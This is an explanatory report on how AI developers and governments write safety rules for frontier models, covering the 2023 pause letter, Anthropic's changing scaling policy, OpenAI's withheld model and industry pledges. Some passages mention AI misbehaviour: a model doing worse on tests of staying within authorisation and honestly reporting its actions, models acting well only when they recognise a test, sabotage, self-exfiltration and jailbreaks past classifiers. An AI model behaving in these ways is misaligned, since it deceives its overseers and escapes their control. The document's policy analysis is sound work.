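# Safety rules for powerful AI developers, and how companies and governments try to write them together

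## What the 2023 open letter asked developers and governments to do

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest of its time. "General" means that one model can write software, draft a contract and answer medical questions without separate training for each. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, so only a few companies do it, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. People in the field call these companies developers or labs. Since 2023, developers and governments have tried, separately and together, to write safety rules for frontier models.

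The rules aim mainly at severe harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as those on jobs, according to a summary by IISD, a policy institute. Two dangers within these categories dominate the debate over frontier models. One is misuse, where somebody uses a model to mount a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. The other is loss of control, which ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes as a hypothesised case in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control could be very costly.

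The best-known early call for joint rules is an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The Institute is a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from new technology. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its latest language model. The Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. It did not mention any developer taking part. The other signatories first saw the letter when the Institute asked them to sign it.

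### A pause, shared protocols and public oversight

The Institute made three demands, and they fall on different people.

The letter took its name from the Institute's call for all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Labs could continue other research and keep selling and improving existing models. The pause had to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out on the first day that the text did not define "powerful" or explain how to verify a pause. The Institute later partly addressed the lack of a definition by arguing that the total computation used in a training run is a fair proxy for a model's power, so a pause could cover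 all runs above some threshold.

The letter asked labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, meaning set procedures that every lab would follow for testing, securing, releasing or stopping a model. Independent outside experts would audit and oversee the protocols. Governments had no role in this part of the plan.

The letter called for governance systems, meaning the laws, public bodies, audits and penalties that support safety protocols. It said developers "must work with policymakers" to speed up the development of these systems, and it listed seven elements they should include at a minimum. Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's policy paper *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) turned most of these elements into detailed proposals.

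| Element in the letter | Proposal in the policy paper |
|---|---|
| New regulators dedicated to AI | National agencies with power to set thresholds for oversight, order impact assessments and enforce their findings |
| Tracking of highly capable models and large pools of computing power | Access to large amounts of computing power only after a full risk assessment; identity checks on the customers of chip and cloud suppliers |
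| Provenance and watermarking, to tell real content from synthetic and to trace leaked models | Standards for identifying AI-generated content; separate measures against leaks |
| Auditing and certification | Compulsory outside audits, and a certificate before deployment |
| Liability for harm that AI causes | Strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, for developers of general-purpose systems |
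| Public funding for technical safety research | More funding |
| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | No separate recommendation |

The paper gives computing power so much attention because governments can count chips and few companies supply them, whereas talent, data and algorithms are much harder to monitor. The Institute even wanted chips with built-in software that would alert regulators to a large unauthorised training run. It conceded in its FAQs that the whole programme would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped that a pause would build the political will to do the rest.

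### "Safe beyond a reasonable doubt"

The protocols had to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase taken from the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. In a footnote, the Institute cited as a precedent the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems must not "pose unreasonable safety risk". That is a weaker standard, because it lets a developer leave some risk in place when there are good grounds for it. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt puts the burden on the developer and leaves very little room for dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure.

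Some early readers who liked the idea of a pause refused to sign because they knew of no audit or protocol that could prove a future system as safe as the letter required. They also worried that the labs might agree on some protocols and declare the standard met. A signatory who disagreed would then have to explain why they had signed a letter that assumed such protocols could be found in six months. Defenders replied that the letter asked for a pause of "at least" six months, so the pause would continue if no protocol met the standard. That reading makes the letter consistent, but it turns a six-month pause into an indefinite one.

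Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, had a similar worry, though he supported the letter on balance. He thought that letting labs develop powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" came close to a ban in practice, since hardly any new technology could meet that standard. He would have demanded certainty that a new system can be contained and does not threaten humanity's existence, and public risk assessments before release. His account of the testing then available suggests that it fell far short of the letter's standard. Before GPT-4 came out, an outside group called ARC tested whether it might threaten humanity's existence, but the version ARC tested was substantially weaker than the final model. Less than two weeks after release, OpenAI added plug-ins, which connect the model to other software and extend what it can do.

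### Who signed, and who objected

More than 1,100 people had signed by the time of Kahn's first-day report. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures in early May 2023 and later more than 31,000. Bengio and Russell signed, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. So did the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, and several researchers at Google's DeepMind. The Institute's list of prominent signatories includes no executives from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, the companies whose work the pause would have stopped. Some early signatures were fake because the letter leaked before its planned release and pranksters added other people's names.

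Signing the letter did not necessarily mean agreeing with its demands. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote *Why They're Worried* for a course at MIT. They contacted 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none of those who responded had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents wanted to get the attention of regulators, the public and developers, for whom the letter might make caution easier to justify. The sample is tiny and covers only signatories who chose to answer, so it does not show how common these views were among the rest. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that all 30,000 signatories supported a pause.

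Some of the letter's sharpest critics also wanted stricter rules for AI. The Institute had cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as *Stochastic Parrots*, and four of its authors soon rejected the letter. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected that the phrase "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do and distracts from existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers, mass data theft and the concentration of power. They agreed with the Institute about watermarking and about not leaving decisions to unelected tech leaders. But they also wanted a legal duty to disclose training data and model designs, and a say for the artists, gig workers and migrants whom these systems affect. The letter's plan included none of these groups among the labs, experts and policymakers who would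 write the rules.

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a similar argument in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. They responded to the letter's warning about machines flooding the world with propaganda by citing the news site CNET, which had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them. Halting new training does nothing about models already in use. They also thought the letter helped the companies it was meant to restrain, by making their products look more powerful than they were and by giving them an excuse to deny outsiders access. Kapoor and Narayanan instead proposed ordinary product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for different uses, such as search engines and medical tools.

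The Future of Life Institute replied that work on present harms is compatible with work on future ones, and that it had backed the EU's AI Act and other measures against present harms. Later evidence has weakened the charge of exaggeration, at least on misuse. By 2026, according to ASIS International, sellers on underground marketplaces were offering pre-packaged AI tools and AI-generated ransomware. The complaint about present harms holds up better, because the pause alone would not have changed any model already deployed.

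Enforcing the pause was another problem. Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*, reported that an interviewer asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, why he could not just email his engineers and tell them to stop. Pichai asked what that would mean if other companies carried on, and saw "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved". The computer scientist Andrew Ng also thought only governments could enforce a moratorium, but he called the proposal "a terrible idea" because they would be halting technologies they do not understand. Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, reported other doubts, including an investor's view that China and Russia would never stop and a remark by the White House science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, that she was not sure "there is a single plug" to pull. Kapoor and Narayanan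 added that a language model of modest size already ran on a 2020 laptop, and that nobody can contain something so easy to copy.

The Institute replied that the pause concerned a "very small pool of actors", and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. This answers the point about the laptop fairly well. Small models spread easily, but training the largest ones takes a huge and visible stock of chips. The Institute's policy paper estimated that GPT-4 had taken about eight times as much computation as the next model. Mowshowitz also thought training was the most promising place to apply a limit. He doubted that six months would slow progress much, but valued the pause as practice in cooperation for when more would depend on it.

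The Institute also had a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, scientists and government experts agreed on rules for resuming the experiments. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because scientists in the field helped to set the limits on their own work at Asilomar, whereas most of the pressure in 2023 came from people who did not run the labs.

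### What happened instead

The six-month pause did not happen. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), executive director Anthony Aguirre complained that AI companies admitted a slowdown might be needed but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" it might occur. The Institute now asked governments to register large stocks of computing power, audit powerful systems, and license their deployment only after the developer had proved them safe. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, said the six months had brought a lot of talk and not enough action.

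After twelve months, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote that the companies had if anything sped up. Governments had done more. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the US government, 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at a British summit, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. Shared safety protocols were still on Aguirre's list of things to be done. His conclusion was that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside", which is a long way from asking labs to write the protocols themselves. (Calls to slow down returned in 2026, by then from inside the industry, as CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reported.)

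### Who should write the rules

There are many options between leaving safety to the labs and imposing it on them. Under self-regulation, an industry writes rules and enforces them on itself. Under co-regulation, the industry drafts some or all of the rules and a public authority approves or enforces them. Co-design is a looser term for any rule-writing in which developers and public officials both shape the text, whoever has the final say. It describes only the drafting, so a co-designed text can become binding law or a promise that nobody enforces. The letter's protocols come close to self-regulation, except that independent experts would help write them and audit compliance. The governance systems it asks for would be co-designed, though the Institute never said who should decide when developers and policymakers disagree.

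In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) explain why neither governments nor AI companies can easily write the rules alone. Legislatures and regulators lack the specialised technical knowledge to turn what the public wants into workable legal requirements, while heavy reliance on self-regulation fails to make companies answer to democratic demands. Hadfield and Clark proposed that governments make AI companies buy oversight from private regulators. Much of the expertise is inside the companies that the rules are supposed to bind, as the pair's own ties to developers illustrate (Hadfield to OpenAI, Clark to Anthropic). Involving those companies in the drafting risks regulatory capture, in which rules serve the regulated industry at the public's expense.

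The labels settle little, since two schemes that both count as co-regulation can work quite differently. Five questions get further:

1. Who drafted the rules? A developer may hold the pen, or merely comment on an official's draft.
2. What do they require? Publishing a document is much easier than holding back a finished model.
3. Who checks? It could be the developer itself, an auditor whom the developer pays, or a public body with a right to see inside.
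4. What does a breach cost? Bad publicity is a price too, but a company may find it cheaper than compliance.
5. How long did the rules take, from the first proposal to the day they applied? Rules written for one generation of models may arrive after the next one is already on sale.

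## What a company's safety framework contains

Developers wrote the first of these rules themselves, in documents called safety frameworks. Each framework sets out one developer's safety protocols for severe risks. The central promise is that if a model turns out to have some dangerous ability, the company will put stated safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, six months after the open letter. Other leading developers then released their own, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a May 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but laws such as California's SB 53 have since made parts of the practice compulsory.

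### From risk areas to safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. It covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to humanity's existence, and leaves other harms to other company policies. For each risk area, Anthropic sets one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stated safeguards once a model reaches them. For each threshold, Anthropic states what it plans to do itself and what it thinks all developers should do. One risk area is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

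| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons: a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current misuse filters, access controls and security, or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
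| New weapons: a model can stand in for the few specialists able to develop novel ones | Extend the same protections to more uses, and brief policymakers on the worst threats | The same argument for well-funded teams |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings: a widely trusted system could plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Report on its models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that no such sabotage will happen |
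| Automated research: models replace or dramatically speed up top research teams, including those that build AI | Log and monitor all critical AI development, research stronger security, test models for dangerous tendencies | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its rivals do. It does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

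Automated research has proved hard to define, and Anthropic reworded its threshold for it in both April and July 2026. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two otherwise would, for reasons that plausibly include AI doing much of the research. Progress compounds, so if a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain, a doubled year brings a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

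Developers judge whether a model has reached a threshold by running evaluations, which test what the model can do or how it tends to behave. In 2024, Anthropic tested how well its models work alone on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Testers have to try hard to draw out what a model can do, because a determined criminal would. Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its 2024 evaluations left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Such gaps can make a model look weaker than it is. At first Anthropic repeated its full tests every three months. It now publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed before.

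The main safeguards against people using a model to make weapons are classifiers, which are separate AI models that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from these classifiers. It also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its restrictions.

Frameworks also cover security, because their other protections don't help once somebody steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough chips can run. In plans from 2024, Anthropic listed controls such as requiring several people to authorise any access to the weights and planting fake weights to catch intruders. For its more dangerous thresholds, Anthropic recommends that developers reach roughly SL4, a level on a security scale from the research institute RAND, so that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely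 to succeed. Anthropic itself promises only to maintain or improve its present protections and to pay for "moonshot" research into better ones.

Some dangers arise before a model is released. Employees may use it through internal tools with looser restrictions than customers face, and a misaligned model inside an AI company could tamper with the training of its successors. Anthropic's rule mostly requires disclosure. If the company finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It recommends controls on internal use that even a chief executive cannot bypass, but does not promise to adopt them.

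Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Anthropic promises "corrective action" if a breach is confirmed, and it may tell the public about serious cases.

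The last part is the rule for when to stop, which has changed more than any other since 2023. A 2025 case shows how the older rule worked.

### Claude Opus 4 and the precautionary switch

At that time Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its models had run under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protecting the weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 safeguards had to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company had to move up a level if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below one.

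In October 2024, before it had a model that needed ASL-3 protections, Anthropic described four layers of defence against misuse: access controls, live filters, slower checks of past conversations, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company's most recent model before Claude Opus 4, did not require ASL-3, but that Anthropic decided to start putting the protections in place because models due soon might need them.

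Claude Opus 4 was the first hard case. Safety evaluators found that it might be able to help novices build biological weapons, according to a TIME article relayed in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3, but under its own rule that uncertainty was enough to apply the stricter safeguards, and it released the model with them on 22 May 2025. Anthropic used live classifiers to block answers and more powerful offline ones to search for jailbreaks that had slipped through. Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that the company also limited outbound network traffic. Model weights are enormous files, so limiting traffic makes them slow to steal and gives security staff time to notice.

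The rule worked as written, and Anthropic added extra protection because it was unsure whether the model needed it. But the safeguards were ready when the model was, so the company never had to choose between delaying the release and breaking its policy.

On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard it was about to meet. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argues that the weapons danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak is more likely to cause this than a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That is a reasonable argument about biological weapons, but the timing did not help the company's credibility. In March, Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level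 below.

### What happened to the commitment to pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its safety procedures. The 2024 revision loosened the rules on testing but kept the promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

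The rewrite of February 2026, version 3.0, removed that promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research institute GovAI, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now commits itself to delay in only two situations, and both depend on its rivals:

- Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
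- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until it matches their safeguards.

Neither covers a close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards. A pause would set a company back most in such a race, and Anthropic considers one likely enough to prepare for. The company may then go ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger others already create. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic also judges the industry-wide danger to be high, it must explain how it weighed its competitors' safeguards and what it did to warn the public. So the 2026 revision replaced a duty to stop with a duty to explain, except in the two situations above. Anthropic adds that it remains free to pause at any time and would "strongly consider"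 it.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who works at the company, gave a personal defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He said that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He conceded that people had easily got the impression that the company had made a commitment it could not undo. One reader replied under the LessWrong copy that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was such a commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the company was giving up on hard commitments altogether, but preferred that it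 do so openly rather than change the policy silently just before a release.

Karnofsky is right about the text, but the critics did lose a reason to believe that Anthropic would stop when stopping was expensive. That reason was always weaker than it looked, because Anthropic had the right to revise the promise.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in papers for its stock market listing that it had met the new version's automated-research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR, an outside evaluator, wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed it by mid-July.

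The determination calls for the measures in the table's last row, such as logging all critical development work, but does not by itself halt anything. Anthropic treats some of these measures as public goals and grades itself against them, and it has met at least one early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which it had planned for January 2027. At the end of November, the company announced a six-week delay for its latest frontier model, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

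### How the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) compares the three developers' frameworks and finds that all three include early-warning tests, monitoring after release, and named people or committees who make decisions. The frameworks differ in how they label danger. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic used its ASLs but has replaced them for future models with the thresholds in the table. There is no common scale, so outsiders can't tell from a High rating at OpenAI how Google DeepMind would rate the same model.

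Mengesha says all three companies firmly promise to halt or withhold deployment if the required safeguards are missing. That description fits Anthropic's policy before the February rewrite, but its promise has since been weaker than those Mengesha attributes to the other two.

The frameworks also differ in the kind of argument they call for. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) names Anthropic and Google DeepMind as developers whose frameworks include safety cases, a method taken from older industries and explained later in this section.

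### The release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The model could carry out more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

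OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stays within what its user has authorised, and the other tested whether it truthfully reports what it did. Both matter more when a model works with less supervision, because the user sees less of what it does along the way.

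This case is good evidence that a company's own standard can stop a finished product in a competitive market, at a real commercial cost. Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4 could not show that, because the model went on sale. The case is weaker evidence that frameworks work as a system of control. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, so the outcome depended on the people in charge taking their own standard seriously.

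### Could a safety case remove reasonable doubt?

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, and makers of cars and medical systems have since adopted it. The writer starts with a main claim, such as "this model is safe to release to the public", and breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The writer must also explain why the evidence supports the claim, because a test result alone does not show that the test measured the right thing.

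Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the danger from misalignment is low. To support this, Anthropic has to address the possibility that a model has severe hidden flaws that affect all its behaviour, which it calls "very unlikely" on four grounds. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests each make such flaws unlikely. Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly and the training methods used for the models in question each make them somewhat unlikely. If the flaws exist anyway, Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that its other defences would prevent a catastrophe.

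The 2023 open letter called for systems that are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard that "somewhat likely" would not meet. Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they do not all fail for the same reason. If three tests each miss a hidden flaw one time in five, and they fail independently, all three miss it one time in 125. But if a model can recognise when someone is testing it, and behaves well whenever it does, the chance that all three miss the flaw could rise back to one in five. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

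A safety case could come closer to the letter's standard for a weak model. If a model fails every relevant task under hard testing, people can be confident that it does not help build weapons. Anthropic expects early arguments about sabotage to rely heavily on such limits in ability. Those limits disappear as models improve, and the company warns that very capable models might manipulate the evidence itself. The standard is therefore easiest to meet for weak models, where it matters least. Safety cases are also designed to meet a lower standard, which is that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Anthropic's Risk Reports must explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk, which is closer to the OECD's "unreasonable safety risk" than to the standard for a criminal conviction.

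Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Engineers work on a safety case from the start of a design until the system goes out of use. AI developers mostly wait until a model is finished, then argue that tests found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where people trust an aircraft because of careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made.

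The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, and that having to argue for safety distorts their thinking. One reply is that a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development. This would improve the record of developers' decisions, such as changing a model's training to keep it from learning about weapons. But better records would remove only part of the doubt about a model's safety, because much of its behaviour emerges from training in ways its developers did not plan, whereas an engineer can usually say what each part of an engine is for.

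### Separate frameworks in a shared crisis

Even a good framework covers only one company. Each developer picks its own thresholds, decides whether it has crossed them and can rewrite them later. At Anthropic, for example, the board approves changes in consultation with the Trust, and the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

Mengesha's main criticism is that the frameworks focus on preventing disaster and contain little about what companies would do together if prevention failed. He imagines a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself, or a cyberattack that disables biosafety systems in research laboratories. The frameworks have no explicit triggers for such cases, which do not fit neatly into one risk area. Developers, cloud providers and governments might first discuss their plans with one another during a crisis.

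Older fields have prepared for emergencies. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report certain disease outbreaks within set times. The International Atomic Energy Agency has standard classifications for nuclear incidents, which prevent arguments about terms in an emergency. AI companies have little incentive to build anything similar, because each would pay for its own preparations while everyone shared the benefit. Vague plans also leave a company more room to bargain with regulators and rivals. Mengesha cites experiments with climate change games, in which players must jointly invest enough to avert a catastrophe. Cooperation collapses when players do not know where the danger point lies, even if they want to cooperate. Developers that disagree about their thresholds face much the same problem.

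He proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and the registry would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. To discourage empty promises, companies could put up money that they would lose if they failed to act. The weak point is that somebody must decide, during a confusing event, whether a company's conditions for acting have been met. Even so, a registry would supply information that Anthropic's current policy lacks. The company's two promises to delay depend on what its competitors are building and how well they protect it, and Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not know enough to tell.

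Companies defend changing their own rules by saying that nobody knew enough in 2023 to write permanent ones. Anthropic (2026) said on the day of the February rewrite that it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings from using it for more than two years. Permanent rules would have locked in the mistakes it found. For example, the company found that testing every three months pushed its staff to run frequent evaluations when they should have been improving them, and that fixed lists of controls for future safety levels were too rigid.

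Learning should sometimes make rules stricter, though, and Anthropic's revisions have gone both ways. It has added thresholds for weapons and automated research, and given the Trust the power to request outside reviews. It has also narrowed the range of attackers it guards against and dropped the general promise to pause. In 2024 the company found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The longer interval may well have produced better tests, but when a company both breaks a rule and relaxes it, outsiders have trouble telling whether it has learned something or merely found the rule inconvenient. Anthropic's preferred solution is for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

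## Voluntary pledges since 2023, and whether companies kept them

Since July 2023, companies have also made safety promises jointly and in public, usually to governments. A company can't quietly rewrite a shared text the way it can rewrite its own safety framework. But outsiders can tell whether a company has kept its promise only if the promise is precise and the company reports what it did.

### The White House commitments of 2023

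In July 2023, the Biden White House secured eight voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* sets out the commitments in about three pages. The companies intended them to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

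*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later scored all 16 companies on each promise.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming by staff and outsiders, who attack a model on purpose to find its flaws | 35% |
| Information sharing | Work towards sharing information about dangerous abilities, and attempts to get past safeguards, with governments and one another | 53% |
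| Security of model weights | Limit access to staff who need it, and look for threats from insiders | 17% or 23% |
| Outside reports of flaws | Reward people who find and report weaknesses | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | Help users tell whether AI made a sound recording or image | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish the abilities, limits and safety tests of major new models | 64% |
| Research on social risks | Study bias, advance privacy and protect children | 55% |
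| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help people understand AI | 35% |

The promises covered less than they appear to. In July 2023, commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders had no obligations under them. In September, the White House changed the threshold to the company's own most powerful model.

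### What the companies could show

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. They disagreed largely because the promises were vague.

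The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this item, 17% and 23%, which differ because they give Palantir no points in one place and full marks in another. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point for security. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the US government, through agreements that gave its AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing. They were also the only companies to show that they had tested for every type of risk on the White House's list. All 16 got the point for reporting what their models can do, which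 also helps to advertise the models.

Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. Most of the points for watermarking went automatically to the half of the companies that made no models that produce sound or images, though the eight that did make them still averaged 84%. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any step in the right direction, whatever else the company did.

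The scoring was stricter than the companies' own assessments, however. Meta received no point for claiming that it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models that anyone could read. Salesforce also received no point for citing its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws, without specifying that the scheme covered its AI systems.

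The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, scored 74% on average, and the other ten companies 41%. The seven original signatories also did much better than the eight that joined in September. This could mean that pledges and industry bodies improve behaviour, but companies that already took safety seriously may have been the first to join. Wang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for the early signatories. They compared companies with one another, not each company before and after it signed, so their scores can't show how much the pledge changed companies' behaviour.

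### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. Nine had already signed the White House commitments, some of them at the launch in July 2023. The other seven were xAI, France's Mistral, the South Korean companies Naver and Samsung, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

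The main promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. The deadline to publish was a big improvement on the 2023 wording, since anyone can check whether a document exists by a given date.

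Seven of the 16 signatories appear in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, about 16 months after the deadline. Five of the seven had published frameworks by then: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Z.ai still had none, and the index's reviewers told Mistral to publish a full one. Anthropic had published its first framework eight months before the Seoul summit, so it was already doing what it pledged.

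The reviewers criticized some published frameworks for lacking measurable thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. They found no procedure at xAI that linked crossing a threshold to the decision to release a model, so the threshold has no practical effect.

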